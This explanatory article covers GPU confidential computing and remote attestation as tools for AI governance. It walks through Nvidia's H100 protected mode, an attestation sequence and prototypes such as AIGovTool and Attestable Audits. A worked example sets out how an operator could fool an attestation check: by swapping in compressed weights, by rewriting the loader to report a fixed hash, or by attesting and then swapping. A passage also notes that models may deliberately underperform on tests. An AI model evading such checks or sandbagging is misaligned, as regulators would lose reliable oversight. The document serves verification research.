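# Demonstrations of AI governance using GPU confidential computing and remote attestation

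## How a GPU can prove what it is running

Confidential computing runs software so that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter it. It includes a procedure called remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a description of the software it has loaded and a remote party checks both the signature and the description. Cloud companies first offered confidential computing and attestation on ordinary processors, largely to customers with sensitive data such as medical or financial records. Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) run most large AI models, made both available on its H100 chip to early users in July 2023 and released them generally in February 2024.

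The feature interests people who work on AI governance because many rules for AI depend on facts that only the company running a model can observe, such as whether the model that answers the public is the one a safety institute examined, or whether a training run took place on the chips the company declared. The company can provide logs, but it writes them itself. A signature from a chip, made with a key the company does not hold, would be better evidence. Since 2023, companies, public institutes and nonprofits have built working demonstrations, some on Nvidia's GPUs and some on ordinary processors. What each can prove depends on exactly what the hardware signs, which is less than one might expect.

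### Enclaves and the key in the chip

On an ordinary server, whoever runs the operating system can read everything in memory. On a rented server, the cloud company's staff can also do so through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of the machine that the hardware blocks all of these people from accessing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an enclave by three properties: nobody outside can access its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

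The useful kind of enclave for AI is the confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, so an administrator who copies that memory from the host gets ciphertext.

The signed proof consists of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a program or file. Changing one bit of the input yields a completely different string, and nobody can in practice construct a second input with the same string. Someone who knows the hash of the right program can therefore check whether a measurement matches it without receiving the program.

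A signed measurement is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture, keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. The fused key and the circuitry around it form the chip's root of trust. Outsiders cannot inspect either. To trust any later signature, they have to take Nvidia's word that the other copies are gone, and assume that nobody has extracted the key from the fuses and that the circuits hash what they are supposed to hash.

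### Nvidia's protected mode

A GPU cannot serve as a complete enclave by itself, because it takes its programs and data from a processor. If the host can access the processor's side, even a genuine GPU will compute whatever the host gives it. Intel (2026) makes this point in the documentation for its attestation service and recommends checking the processor and GPU together. Nvidia's protected mode therefore requires a confidential virtual machine on a suitable Intel or AMD processor. According to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, the basic arrangement on Hopper, the chip generation of the H100 and H200, gives each virtual machine one GPU. Other arrangements join up to eight. The next generation, Blackwell, also has the protected mode, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as having it too.

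*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is the fullest independent account. It assumes an adversary who controls the host and can change the GPU's settings, overwrite its firmware, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another and record the traffic between processor and GPU. The protected mode counters each of these attacks with a separate mechanism.

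A chain of checks at start-up protects the GPU against altered firmware. A small controller on the GPU verifies its own firmware, then that of the processor that manages the GPU, which then verifies a third controller with security duties. Each stage runs only code that carries Nvidia's signature. This process, called secure boot, doesn't rule out old firmware with a known vulnerability, because that firmware also carries a valid signature. Measured boot therefore records hashes of the firmware and security settings, so that an outsider can later check which version is present and whether the settings are correct.

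A firewall keeps the host out of the running GPU. Nvidia can set aside most of the GPU's memory, 90 per cent for example, as a protected region that the host cannot read or write. The firewall also hides most of the control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to control the chip. Gu and colleagues tested the register protection on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in protected mode. They read each chip's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per chip. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value. In protected mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 0.19 per cent returned an error code, but 1,042 locations, about 0.02 per cent, still returned a non-zero value. Nvidia has not published a description of those locations, and Gu and colleagues called on the company to explain what they do.

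Data still has to travel between the processor and the GPU over a connection that the chip owner, who physically holds the hardware and runs the host system, can tap. When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way to derive a common key over a line that others may be monitoring. From that secret they derive many working keys, including 32 for the GPU's copy engines. The virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside its protected region. An authentication tag on each message exposes any alteration, and a counter that both ends advance in step makes a replayed message fail. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster alternative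 for Blackwell that encrypts the link itself and removes the buffer. The paper presents this as a future option, which the processor must also support.

Gu and colleagues found that, despite the encryption, the host can still read the headers of the command queue between driver and GPU, and can get some indication of a transfer's size from how long it takes. These leaks matter to a party protecting secrets, but forged measurements would be far worse for someone checking whether a report is true, and the study describes no way to forge them. The inspection was partial because only one component of Nvidia's software, the kernel module, has public source code. For the rest, the researchers had to rely on patents, talks and forum posts, two of which disagree even on which controller inside the GPU produces the attestation report.

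The H100 has three confidential computing settings. It behaves as an ordinary GPU when the mode is off, and all the protections apply when it is on. The developer setting keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters, which programmers use to tune their code and an onlooker could use to infer what the chip is doing. The signed report covers the security settings, so a verifier can reject a GPU in developer mode. Changing the setting requires a reset, during which the GPU wipes its memory. Nvidia says the GPU runs at up to 98 per cent of its normal speed with the protections on.

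The chip owner controls the host, and so decides whether to turn on the protected mode. Attestation can show an outsider that the mode is on, but it cannot turn the mode on, and an owner who leaves it off has no report to show. Any governance scheme based on attestation therefore needs a rule that treats a missing report as a failure.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to check a distant server with one H100 and an Intel processor. The exchange runs roughly as follows.

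1. The auditor sends a random number of at least 128 bits to the confidential virtual machine. Both reports must come back with this number tied in. Without it, the chip owner could replay a report saved last month, when the right software was running.

2. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine. It contains measurements of what the machine loaded, along with a field that software inside the machine may fill. That software uses the field to bind in the random number and a newly made public key, whose private half stays inside the enclave.

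3. The GPU signs a report of its own. The driver hands it the random number, and the GPU returns 64 measurement records, each with the hash of some piece of firmware or configuration, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. It signs with an attestation key that it generates afresh at every full reset. The fused identity key signs the certificate for that attestation key, which ties the report to one physical chip.

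4. The verifier checks the certificates. For the GPU there are five, leading from the attestation key through the device's identity up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver might supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

5. The verifier compares measurements with expected values. Nvidia publishes a signed file of correct hashes for every release of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in a known state. For the virtual machine Nvidia has no list, because its contents are the user's own, and the parties must settle the expected value among themselves.

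6. The verifier issues its findings as a signed token, and the auditor decides whether they are good enough.

7. If they are, a key server releases a secret. It encrypts a decryption key with the public key from step 2, so that only the enclave which produced the report can use it. The virtual machine's user switches the GPU to its "ready" state, and work begins.

The last step makes attestation useful in practice. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are stored encrypted, and the enclave can decrypt them only after passing the check. A user can protect a prompt in the same way by encrypting it to the enclave's key, and an examiner could do the same with confidential test questions.

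Step 6 depends partly on judgement. In one sample token that Intel prints, which is valid for five minutes, both GPUs pass, but the processor's platform has the status "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed beside it. The token accurately records that the machine lacks current patches, and the recipient must have decided beforehand whether to accept that. Nertney describes similar discretion in Nvidia's own service, where the verifier's owner may at one stage accept a device despite a known mismatch.

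### Who does the checking

Nvidia runs its own verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nvidia's *Advanced Documentation* labels it the most secure of three options. The other two are a local verifier and a customer-managed arrangement. According to Nvidia's *NRAS Introduction*, the service itself runs in an attested enclave.

Intel's service, Trust Authority, covers the processor and GPU in one request. It verifies the processor's report itself, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, and places Nvidia's signed answer inside its own token. Intel calls this composite attestation. If Nvidia's service does not respond, Intel issues no token. Intel can also use a local copy of Nvidia's verifier instead of calling Nvidia's service, but the local copy still gets its expected values and certificate status from Nvidia. For sites with no outside connection, Nertney mentions fully local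 checking but warns that the revocation data may be stale.

If a local verifier runs on the chip owner's machine, a remote auditor sees only its verdict and needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the verifier. Running the verifier inside the confidential virtual machine helps, because the processor's measurements can then cover it too. Every arrangement still depends on Nvidia, which supplies the GPU's identity and the list of correct hashes, so an inspector who distrusts the company gains little by using Intel for verification.

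### Which chip, which software, which model

Proving what a GPU is running involves three claims, each supported by different evidence.

The chip claim, supported by the device certificate, is that a particular genuine GPU took part. In Intel's sample tokens, the claim appears as a hardware model (GB100 for a Blackwell chip) and a number unique to the device. Of the three claims, this one needs the least from the user, since Nvidia supplies the key, the certificate and the means of checking both.

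The software claim is that known code was running. Nvidia's published hashes are enough to verify this for the GPU's firmware and driver. For all other software, the evidence is the measurement of the virtual machine, and what that covers depends on how the machine was built. Intel's token has one register for the machine's initial contents and four more that later boot stages can add to. Unless each stage hashes the next before starting it, the measurements cover the operating system but not the application.

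A hash of the program also doesn't help an auditor who does not know what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code, and they prefer a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same output whoever runs it. Each party can then compile the source and confirm that the result has the hash in the report. Some programs enforce a policy, which is the set of rules agreed for a run about which code may execute, on which inputs, and what may leave the enclave. In that case, the software claim also covers the policy.

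The hardware gives no direct evidence for the model claim, which is that a particular AI model was running. Intel's sample tokens list the device number, the driver and firmware versions, the certificate checks and the virtual machine's measurements, but have no field for an AI model. The expected values that Nvidia publishes don't cover AI models either. The IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page at the internet standards body, prints sample entries from Nvidia's public service, and they refer to GPU drivers, start-up firmware, network cards and switches. AI models are missing because their weights reach the GPU after boot, as data over the encrypted link, and the GPU handles them like any other large array of numbers.

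The virtual machine's measurement does not show which model is running either. An enclave program for AI is usually a loader that fetches a model, decrypts it and runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the loader free of anything specific to one model, and point out that the same program can then serve many models. The measurement therefore stays the same whichever model the loader runs.

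Key release does not prove which model is running either. In the same design, the model's owner controls the key that protects the weights. This keeps the weights from the cloud company, but it doesn't help a regulator who doubts the owner, since the owner can encrypt any file with that key.

The software therefore has to identify the model. The loader must compute a hash of the weights it loads and pass this weight hash to the processor, which includes it in the signed report. The field that carries the public key in step 2 can also carry the weight hash. The proof then depends on both the processor's signature, which shows which loader is running, and the loader's source code, which shows that it reports the true hash of whatever it loads. A developer can also write the approved hash into the loader and have it stop if the weights don't match, in which case the measurement of the software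 is enough to identify the model.

This works only if the loader copies the weights into protected memory, then hashes and runs that same copy. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can swap the file in between. Developers often alter a model's behaviour with a supplementary set of weights or a standing instruction placed before every prompt, and a hash of the main file covers neither. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and the hash can be matched to "the model the institute tested" only if somebody recorded it at the time of the test.

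### A worked example: the compressed copy

Suppose a company has agreed with a regulator to serve one particular model, which has 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each in a 140-gigabyte file. When demand rises, the company replaces the file with a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter, or about 35 gigabytes. The copy is cheaper to run and answers most questions in much the same way, but nobody has repeated the safety tests on it. The table shows the evidence the regulator receives in five situations. All the values are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

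| Situation | Device certificate | GPU firmware and driver | Virtual machine | Weight hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed model, loader does not hash | GPU 4417 | a1f0 | 51ad | none |
| Compressed copy, same loader | GPU 4417 | a1f0 | 51ad | none |
| Agreed model, loader hashes the weights | GPU 4417 | a1f0 | e220 | 7c1e |
| Compressed copy, same hashing loader | GPU 4417 | a1f0 | e220 | b904 |
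| Compressed copy, loader rewritten to report 7c1e | GPU 4417 | a1f0 | f3d8 | 7c1e |

If the loader does not hash, the regulator cannot detect the swap from the token. The signatures are valid before and after. The token correctly shows that the chip is genuine, its firmware is current and the loader is the approved one, but these facts have no bearing on the question the regulator cares about.

With the hashing loader, the weight hash changes from 7c1e to b904, although the device certificate and the measurements of the GPU and the virtual machine still match. The regulator can detect this without the weights, using only the value 7c1e recorded at the time of the tests.

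An operator who understands the scheme will try to falsify the weight hash by editing the loader so that it always reports 7c1e. The hash then looks right, but the edited loader's measurement is f3d8 instead of e220, so the regulator refuses it. The regulator can rely on this software claim only if someone read the source code behind e220 before approving it. If the original loader had contained a hidden switch that prints a fixed hash, the measurement would have stayed e220 each time the operator swapped the weights.

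The operator could also attest with the agreed model loaded, then load the compressed copy an hour later. To catch this, a well-written loader computes a new hash at each load, and the regulator can request new reports at times the operator cannot predict. Nvidia's software release notes recommend regular attestation. Alternatively, the operator could run the agreed model on one server for the regulator and send customers to another. Reports sent only to the regulator would not reveal this, but a customer's own software can detect it if it requests the attestation itself and encrypts each prompt to the enclave's key, which is one of the methods that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

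### Cooperation and cheating

The operator in the example swaps a file and rewrites a program but never touches the hardware. A hostile chip owner goes further. Here the term means an owner who wants the attestation to state something false and has the time, money and physical access to attempt it. In a cooperative demonstration, every party follows the protocol and nobody tries to defeat it. Such a test can show that the parts work together, that the software runs at a tolerable speed and that an honest party can prove its honesty, but it can't measure how difficult or expensive it would be to produce a false attestation.

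The difference matters because Nvidia designed the protected mode for cloud computing, where the tenant chooses the software and wants protection from the company that owns the machine. Both want the computation to go as the tenant intends. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the mode should withstand threats including software attacks and simple physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection between processor and GPU, but they place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. In governance, the party under inspection may own the building, the servers and the model, and may also have written the loader. In that case, the same company is both the tenant the mode protects and the host it shuts out, and the only outsider is the party reading the report.

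## The first prototypes, built on ordinary processors

On 30 November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a startup that specialises in enclaves, published AIGovTool, one of the earliest governance prototypes. It was designed for leasing a model to an untrusted chip owner. In 2025 computer scientists at the University of Cambridge presented a second system, for safety tests in which the developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other. Both systems ran on ordinary processors, without GPUs, which limited them to small models.

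### A model on loan

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a case in which a "custodian" leases a powerful model it owns to a "borrower", who runs it on its own servers. With ordinary software, the borrower could easily copy the weights without the custodian noticing. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, reliably track how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to stop that use. The Institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to allied countries this way.

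AIGovTool extends BlindAI, Mithril's open-source server for running models inside an enclave. It relies on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects a single program, whereas TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the process. The enclave starts on the borrower's server without a model, contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report. If the report matches the approved code, the custodian sends the model over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Before every query, the enclave then checks with the custodian's server that the user has not used up an agreed budget. A user who has must wait for the custodian to grant more.

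The off-switch depends on the same check. When the custodian shuts down its own server, the enclave stops receiving approvals and rejects all queries. A borrower can't get around this by cutting the network connection, because the enclave also rejects queries when it receives no response. However, a fault at the custodian's end also stops an honest borrower.

Mithril demonstrated both functions with COVIDNet, a neural network that checks chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19, and published instructions for running the system on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In one recording, a user reaches the quota. In another, the enclave denies a user access after the custodian's server has gone down. The quota counted queries, which is a reasonable measure of use for a network that takes one image at a time but would be a poor one for a language model, where one query can need far more computing than another.

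The demonstration therefore covered confidentiality and controlled use, both for the custodian's benefit, and did not include a regulator. The enclave served whatever model the custodian sent, so an outsider could not use it to check whether a developer had deployed the same model that the developer had tested, even though the Institute gives the need for such checks as a reason for the project.

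### What the borrower could still try

Mithril Security's *Threat model* for BlindAI treats the operating system as untrusted and assumes that it may return false answers when the enclave requests a service. It also covers software side channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from, for example, how long a calculation takes. It excludes physical side channels, invasive attacks that open up the chip, and attacks that only make the service unavailable. Mithril considered invasive attacks irrelevant to real use.

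These exclusions may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company. In the leasing case, however, the borrower has the machine in its own building, and the exclusions leave out the main advantage that possession gives it. The threat model also assumes that the model and data are trustworthy because the client owns them, which a regulator checking the client could not assume. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures and that the prototype was not necessarily fit for deployment.

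Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), outside reviewers from the security firm Quarkslab, examined BlindAI's server software and reported eight findings, none of them critical or exploitable. They rated one as low severity because an attacker could exhaust the server's memory by uploading many models. The other seven were informational, including one that the software used zero instead of a fresh random number when it requested a signed report. The review did not cover the client, the program that checks the attestation on the user's side, and the auditors warned that attackers could easily use the client as a way in.

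### Provenance, and a detour to reach GPUs

A second joint project, AICert, dealt with provenance, meaning evidence of how a model was made. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, explain why publishing the code and data does not prove how a model was trained. Training a model twice with the same code and data can produce different weights, so a sceptic cannot confirm a developer's account by repeating the training, even if they can afford to. The training therefore has to be recorded as it happens.

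AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers that stores and signs hashes. The TPM first records the firmware, the boot software and critical system files. It then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that anyone with access to the training inputs can then check them against the certificate.

The TPM let Mithril include GPUs that have no protected mode, but it gives weaker protection than an enclave because it records what the machine loaded without encrypting the machine's memory. AICert used a virtual TPM, which the cloud company supplies in software, so anyone relying on the certificate has to trust that company. AICert covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on data publicly available online. It could show which dataset was used, but could not detect whether someone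 had poisoned it. Aguirre and Millet reported that no third party had audited the system and that its robustness was untested. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advised readers not to use AICert in production because it was still under development in August 2025.

Mithril did not develop the leasing tool further. It stopped maintaining BlindAI, and it made no changes to AIGovTool's public code repository (Mithril Security, 2023) between the day of the announcement and April 2025. The company moved on to a GPU system. Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) describes a prototype, written for an OpenAI grant, that serves the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Nvidia's A100, the chip generation before the H100. The prototype again uses a virtual TPM and relies on the hypervisor to keep others out, so it does not protect the data from whoever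 controls the hypervisor.

BlindLlama-v2 improves on AIGovTool in what it measures. Its disk image holds both the model's weights and the network rules, which allow only the model's answers to leave. The user's software checks the image's hash before sending a prompt and ends the connection if an operator has swapped the model or loosened the rules.

### An audit in which both sides keep their secrets

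A certificate of training inputs does not show how the finished model performs. An outside auditor can test the model, but developers are unwilling to hand over the weights. The auditor also needs to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both parties send their material into an enclave on a machine that neither has to trust. The auditor shows the test code and questions only to a regulator, who agrees to them beforehand.

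The protocol has three steps. The first, preparation, is optional. An enclave receives the developer's full model, compresses it and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. An outsider can then verify that a compressed file comes from a known model, which the regulator in the earlier example of the compressed copy could not do. The statement does not show that the two versions behave alike, but Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the compressed version audited and serve the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation.

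In the audit itself, the developer and the auditor each check a fresh enclave's attestation report and upload their contribution, encrypted with the enclave's key. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops malicious code in the model or the tests from interfering with the record. Only one aggregate score comes out. The enclave signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public list to which entries can be added but not removed. (The paper's pseudocode puts only the hashes under the signature and publishes the score beside them. An implementer should follow the text, because otherwise anyone could alter the score.)

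In the last step, the public uses the model. Before the serving enclave accepts a prompt, it downloads the audit records from the log and includes them in its attestation report. It also hashes the model that the developer loads and shuts down if the hash does not match the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. Users whose software checks these statements can detect an operator who serves them a model other than the audited one. A user who receives a harmful answer can also take the statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

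The user still has to accept a score from a test they cannot read, and so depends on the regulator's judgement of the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention in their introduction the danger that a model may deliberately underperform when tested, but the protocol does not detect this, because the model has the same hash when tested and when deployed.

### Whom the audit protocol guards against

Schnabl and colleagues assume stronger attackers than Mithril did. One may intercept and alter network traffic. Another may have physical or administrator access and use it to copy memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state or exploit side channels. They exclude attacks that only block the service. To defend against the physical attacker, they rely on the enclave's isolation and memory encryption. Their case for this defence is theoretical, and they report no attempt to attack the prototype.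 The published protocol also omits key rotation and protection against replayed messages, though they note that a real system needs both.

The parties must trust whoever makes the enclave. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, each of which holds a whole virtual machine. Amazon designs the technology, signs the attestation reports and owns the data centres, so the prototype's protection against physical attacks assumes that the attacker is not Amazon.

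As a partial remedy, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers and letting each reader decide whose signature to trust. A forger would then have to defeat the security of the maker that the reader trusts. However, this makes secrecy worse, because every enclave holds the weights and the test questions, and breaking any one of them reveals both. Cryptographic proofs of a model's output would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues say they are orders of magnitude slower.

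### What the audits cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, XSum has news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat has abusive prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They repeated the tests on two ordinary processor set-ups and on an Nvidia L40S GPU, which ran the model uncompressed.

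| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure comes from the first two rows, where a token from the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as one from an ordinary processor with the same number of working cores. This is mainly because the enclave needs a machine twice the size, with half the cores left to the host system, and that machine costs twice as much per hour. The enclave also slows the calculation by about 10 per cent.

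Dividing the enclave's price by the GPU's gives a cost ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction and conclusion give this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary four-core processor with the GPU. The GPU produces 100,000 tokens in a little over eight minutes, while the enclave needs about 15 hours.

The three processor runs used the same compressed model, but their accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute mainly to randomness in how the model picks its words. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the model would have passed twice and failed once. A signature proves that a particular run produced a particular score, so a regulator would need more questions or repeated runs before treating a small difference as real.

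The same caution applies to auditing a compressed copy in place of the original. The enclave version scored 7.5 points below the uncompressed one on MMLU, although some of that gap came from answers the marking program could not read. On ToxicChat, the two versions gave toxic replies to 12 and 13 of 500 prompts (2.4 and 2.6 per cent), too few to establish that compression leaves a model's safety unchanged.

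### From processors to GPUs

Memory is the more obvious limit on the size of a model in a processor enclave. A Nitro enclave has no disk and keeps its files in memory, so a program can need several times as much memory as its image takes up. The Cambridge team therefore sent the weights into the enclave after start-up, which took up to two minutes. The machine had roughly 32 gigabytes of memory in all, too little for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which takes up about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

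A larger machine would solve that, and Schnabl and colleagues expect it to reduce the overhead too. Speed is the harder limit, because a conventional language model uses all its parameters for every token and a processor has few cores to share the work. If speed falls in proportion to size, a 70-billion-parameter model on the same four cores would produce about one token every five seconds. That would be fast enough for a short multiple-choice test but too slow for a long examination or a public service.

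The protocol does not depend on a CPU doing the arithmetic. When a GPU runs the model, the enclave can still hash the weights it receives, accept encrypted material from two parties that distrust each other, release only a score and sign each answer. Schnabl and colleagues chose Nitro as a lowest common denominator and say that the design also fits Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, which can be connected to an H100. They estimate that a version on GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but they did not build one. Nvidia claims up to 98 per cent of normal speed, which would imply a much smaller overhead.

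## The 2024 test by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined

In 2024, before the Cambridge team made that estimate, OpenMined ran a small evaluation inside a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software for studying data whose owners will not release it, and the institute is a government body that examines advanced models. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test as the first practical one they know of to use H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. Each author works for one of the three organisations that took part.

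Like the Cambridge audits, the test addressed the conflict between keeping a developer's model weights secret and keeping an evaluator's questions secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Evaluators usually query a model through the developer's interface, so the questions pass through the developer's servers and the evaluator has only a promise that nobody stores them. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back their fully private set.

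### PySyft before the enclave

OpenMined's main product is PySyft, an open-source Python library that lets researchers query data on someone else's server without seeing the data. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the French video platform Dailymotion used it in 2023. Dailymotion put records of its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up records in the same format. The researchers wrote code to check whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the code and allowed it to run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify these videos.

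That arrangement works when only one side has a secret, because the code can run wherever the secret is kept. In a safety evaluation with private questions, both sides have secrets, so OpenMined used an enclave, as the Cambridge team did.

OpenMined says the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, named it as one of 11 technical partners. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy first supported OpenMined in September 2023. Good Ventures lists a further grant of about $10.9 million over two years for using PySyft and enclaves to evaluate frontier models.

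### Three servers and two verifiers

Anthropic and the Institute each set up a cluster of at least two ordinary servers and installed a PySyft server program, called a Datasite, on it. A Datasite stores its owner's private assets and controls what others may do with them. The third location was a confidential container, a packaged program running inside an enclave, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave combined an AMD processor, using SEV-SNP, with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and OpenMined installed PySyft there too. To connect the three locations, the parties had to change their firewall rules and explicitly approve each route.

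Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a freely downloadable language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of one of its own models. The Institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential dataset. The system treated both as secret, but a leak would not have exposed any confidential information.

Microsoft's attestation service acted as the verifier for the CPU side of the enclave, and Nvidia's did so for the GPU. Trask and colleagues call these services "relying parties", though that term normally means whoever acts on a verifier's findings. They write that participants need not trust the cloud company or the cloud account holder, because the signatures are rooted in the hardware and anyone could run the verification service.

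In the test, though, Microsoft owned the machine and also ran one of the two attestation services that verified it. A party that suspected Microsoft of tampering would have wanted someone else to check AMD's signature. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that participants have to trust whoever runs the attestation service.

### From mock data to a result

Each party began by placing a mock version of its private asset on its Datasite, with the same format and commands as the real one. A researcher from either organisation could then write and debug a complete evaluation without access to the real model or questions.

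The researcher next submitted code for approval. In a small example from OpenMined's *Code API (.code)*, the researcher writes a function that adds up the columns of a table, tries it on mock numbers and sends it to the data's owner as a request. In the 2024 test, the Institute supplied code that fed its questions to the model. PySyft did not restrict what the code could contain, and the code could include packages written by other people.

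Three kinds of policy accompanied the code. Input policies fix which assets the code may use, output policies govern what it may release and how often, and runtime policies set the conditions under which it may run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains two standard policies. "ExactMatch" ties a function to one named asset, so that nobody can get approval for a harmless dataset and then run the code on a sensitive one. "OutputPolicyExecuteOnce" allows a single run. Such limits matter because answers that are harmless separately can reveal more when combined. For example, someone who learns a model's total score on five questions, and then on four of them, can work out its score on the fifth.

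These policies can't verify that the code is safe to run. In one of OpenMined's examples, the function returns the data it receives. The attached policy limits the number of runs and selects which named outputs may leave, but it does not check what those outputs contain. Only a person reading the function would notice that it gives the data away. OpenMined says PySyft depends on manual code review for this reason, and that owners who want automatic rules, such as releasing only totals, have to write them.

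Both organisations then reviewed the code, the policies and the settings for the run, and each had a veto. They signed all the code that would run in the enclave, without seeing each other's assets. They could also consult a shared log of every action in the project.

At this stage, PySyft automatically used attestation to check the enclave before any operation. Each party could also use the verification services to check whether the measurements matched what it expected. The measurements covered the start-up firmware, the virtual machine and the application. The application was PySyft, so the attestation could show that the genuine program was running. The parties relied on PySyft itself to refuse any code they had not approved, so the attestation would have remained valid even if PySyft had a flaw in how it handled approvals.

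Once both sides had approved, the researcher started the run. The two Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels, and the GPU ran the evaluation. Only the researcher received the result. The enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

### Twenty-eight minutes

The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the evaluation, run it and deliver the result, with everyone on the same call. They spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent, waiting for the assets to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours" once the assets were in place, which is consistent with OpenMined's figure.

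Trask and colleagues consider the 71 seconds uninteresting, because more engineering would shorten them. They put the slowdown from the GPU's protected mode at less than 5 per cent, citing *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The November 2024 version of that paper reports slowdowns below 7 per cent for most queries and, in the worst case, an average of just under 9 per cent across a model's queries. The slowdown comes mostly from moving encrypted data between processor and GPU, so it is greatest for small models, which spend little time computing. On an H100, an 8-billion-parameter model slowed by 6.9 per cent and a 70-billion-parameter model had no measurable slowdown. GPT-2 is smaller than either, so 5 per cent is probably too low for this test. For the newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell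 GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports slowdowns of 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent on standard software.

The test was designed to study the other 27 minutes. Trask and colleagues write that their pilot is about how two organisations jointly approve a computation, and that other researchers had already examined enclaves in depth. Nobody had shown whether organisations with different ideas of what is confidential could use an enclave to agree on a computation and enforce the agreement.

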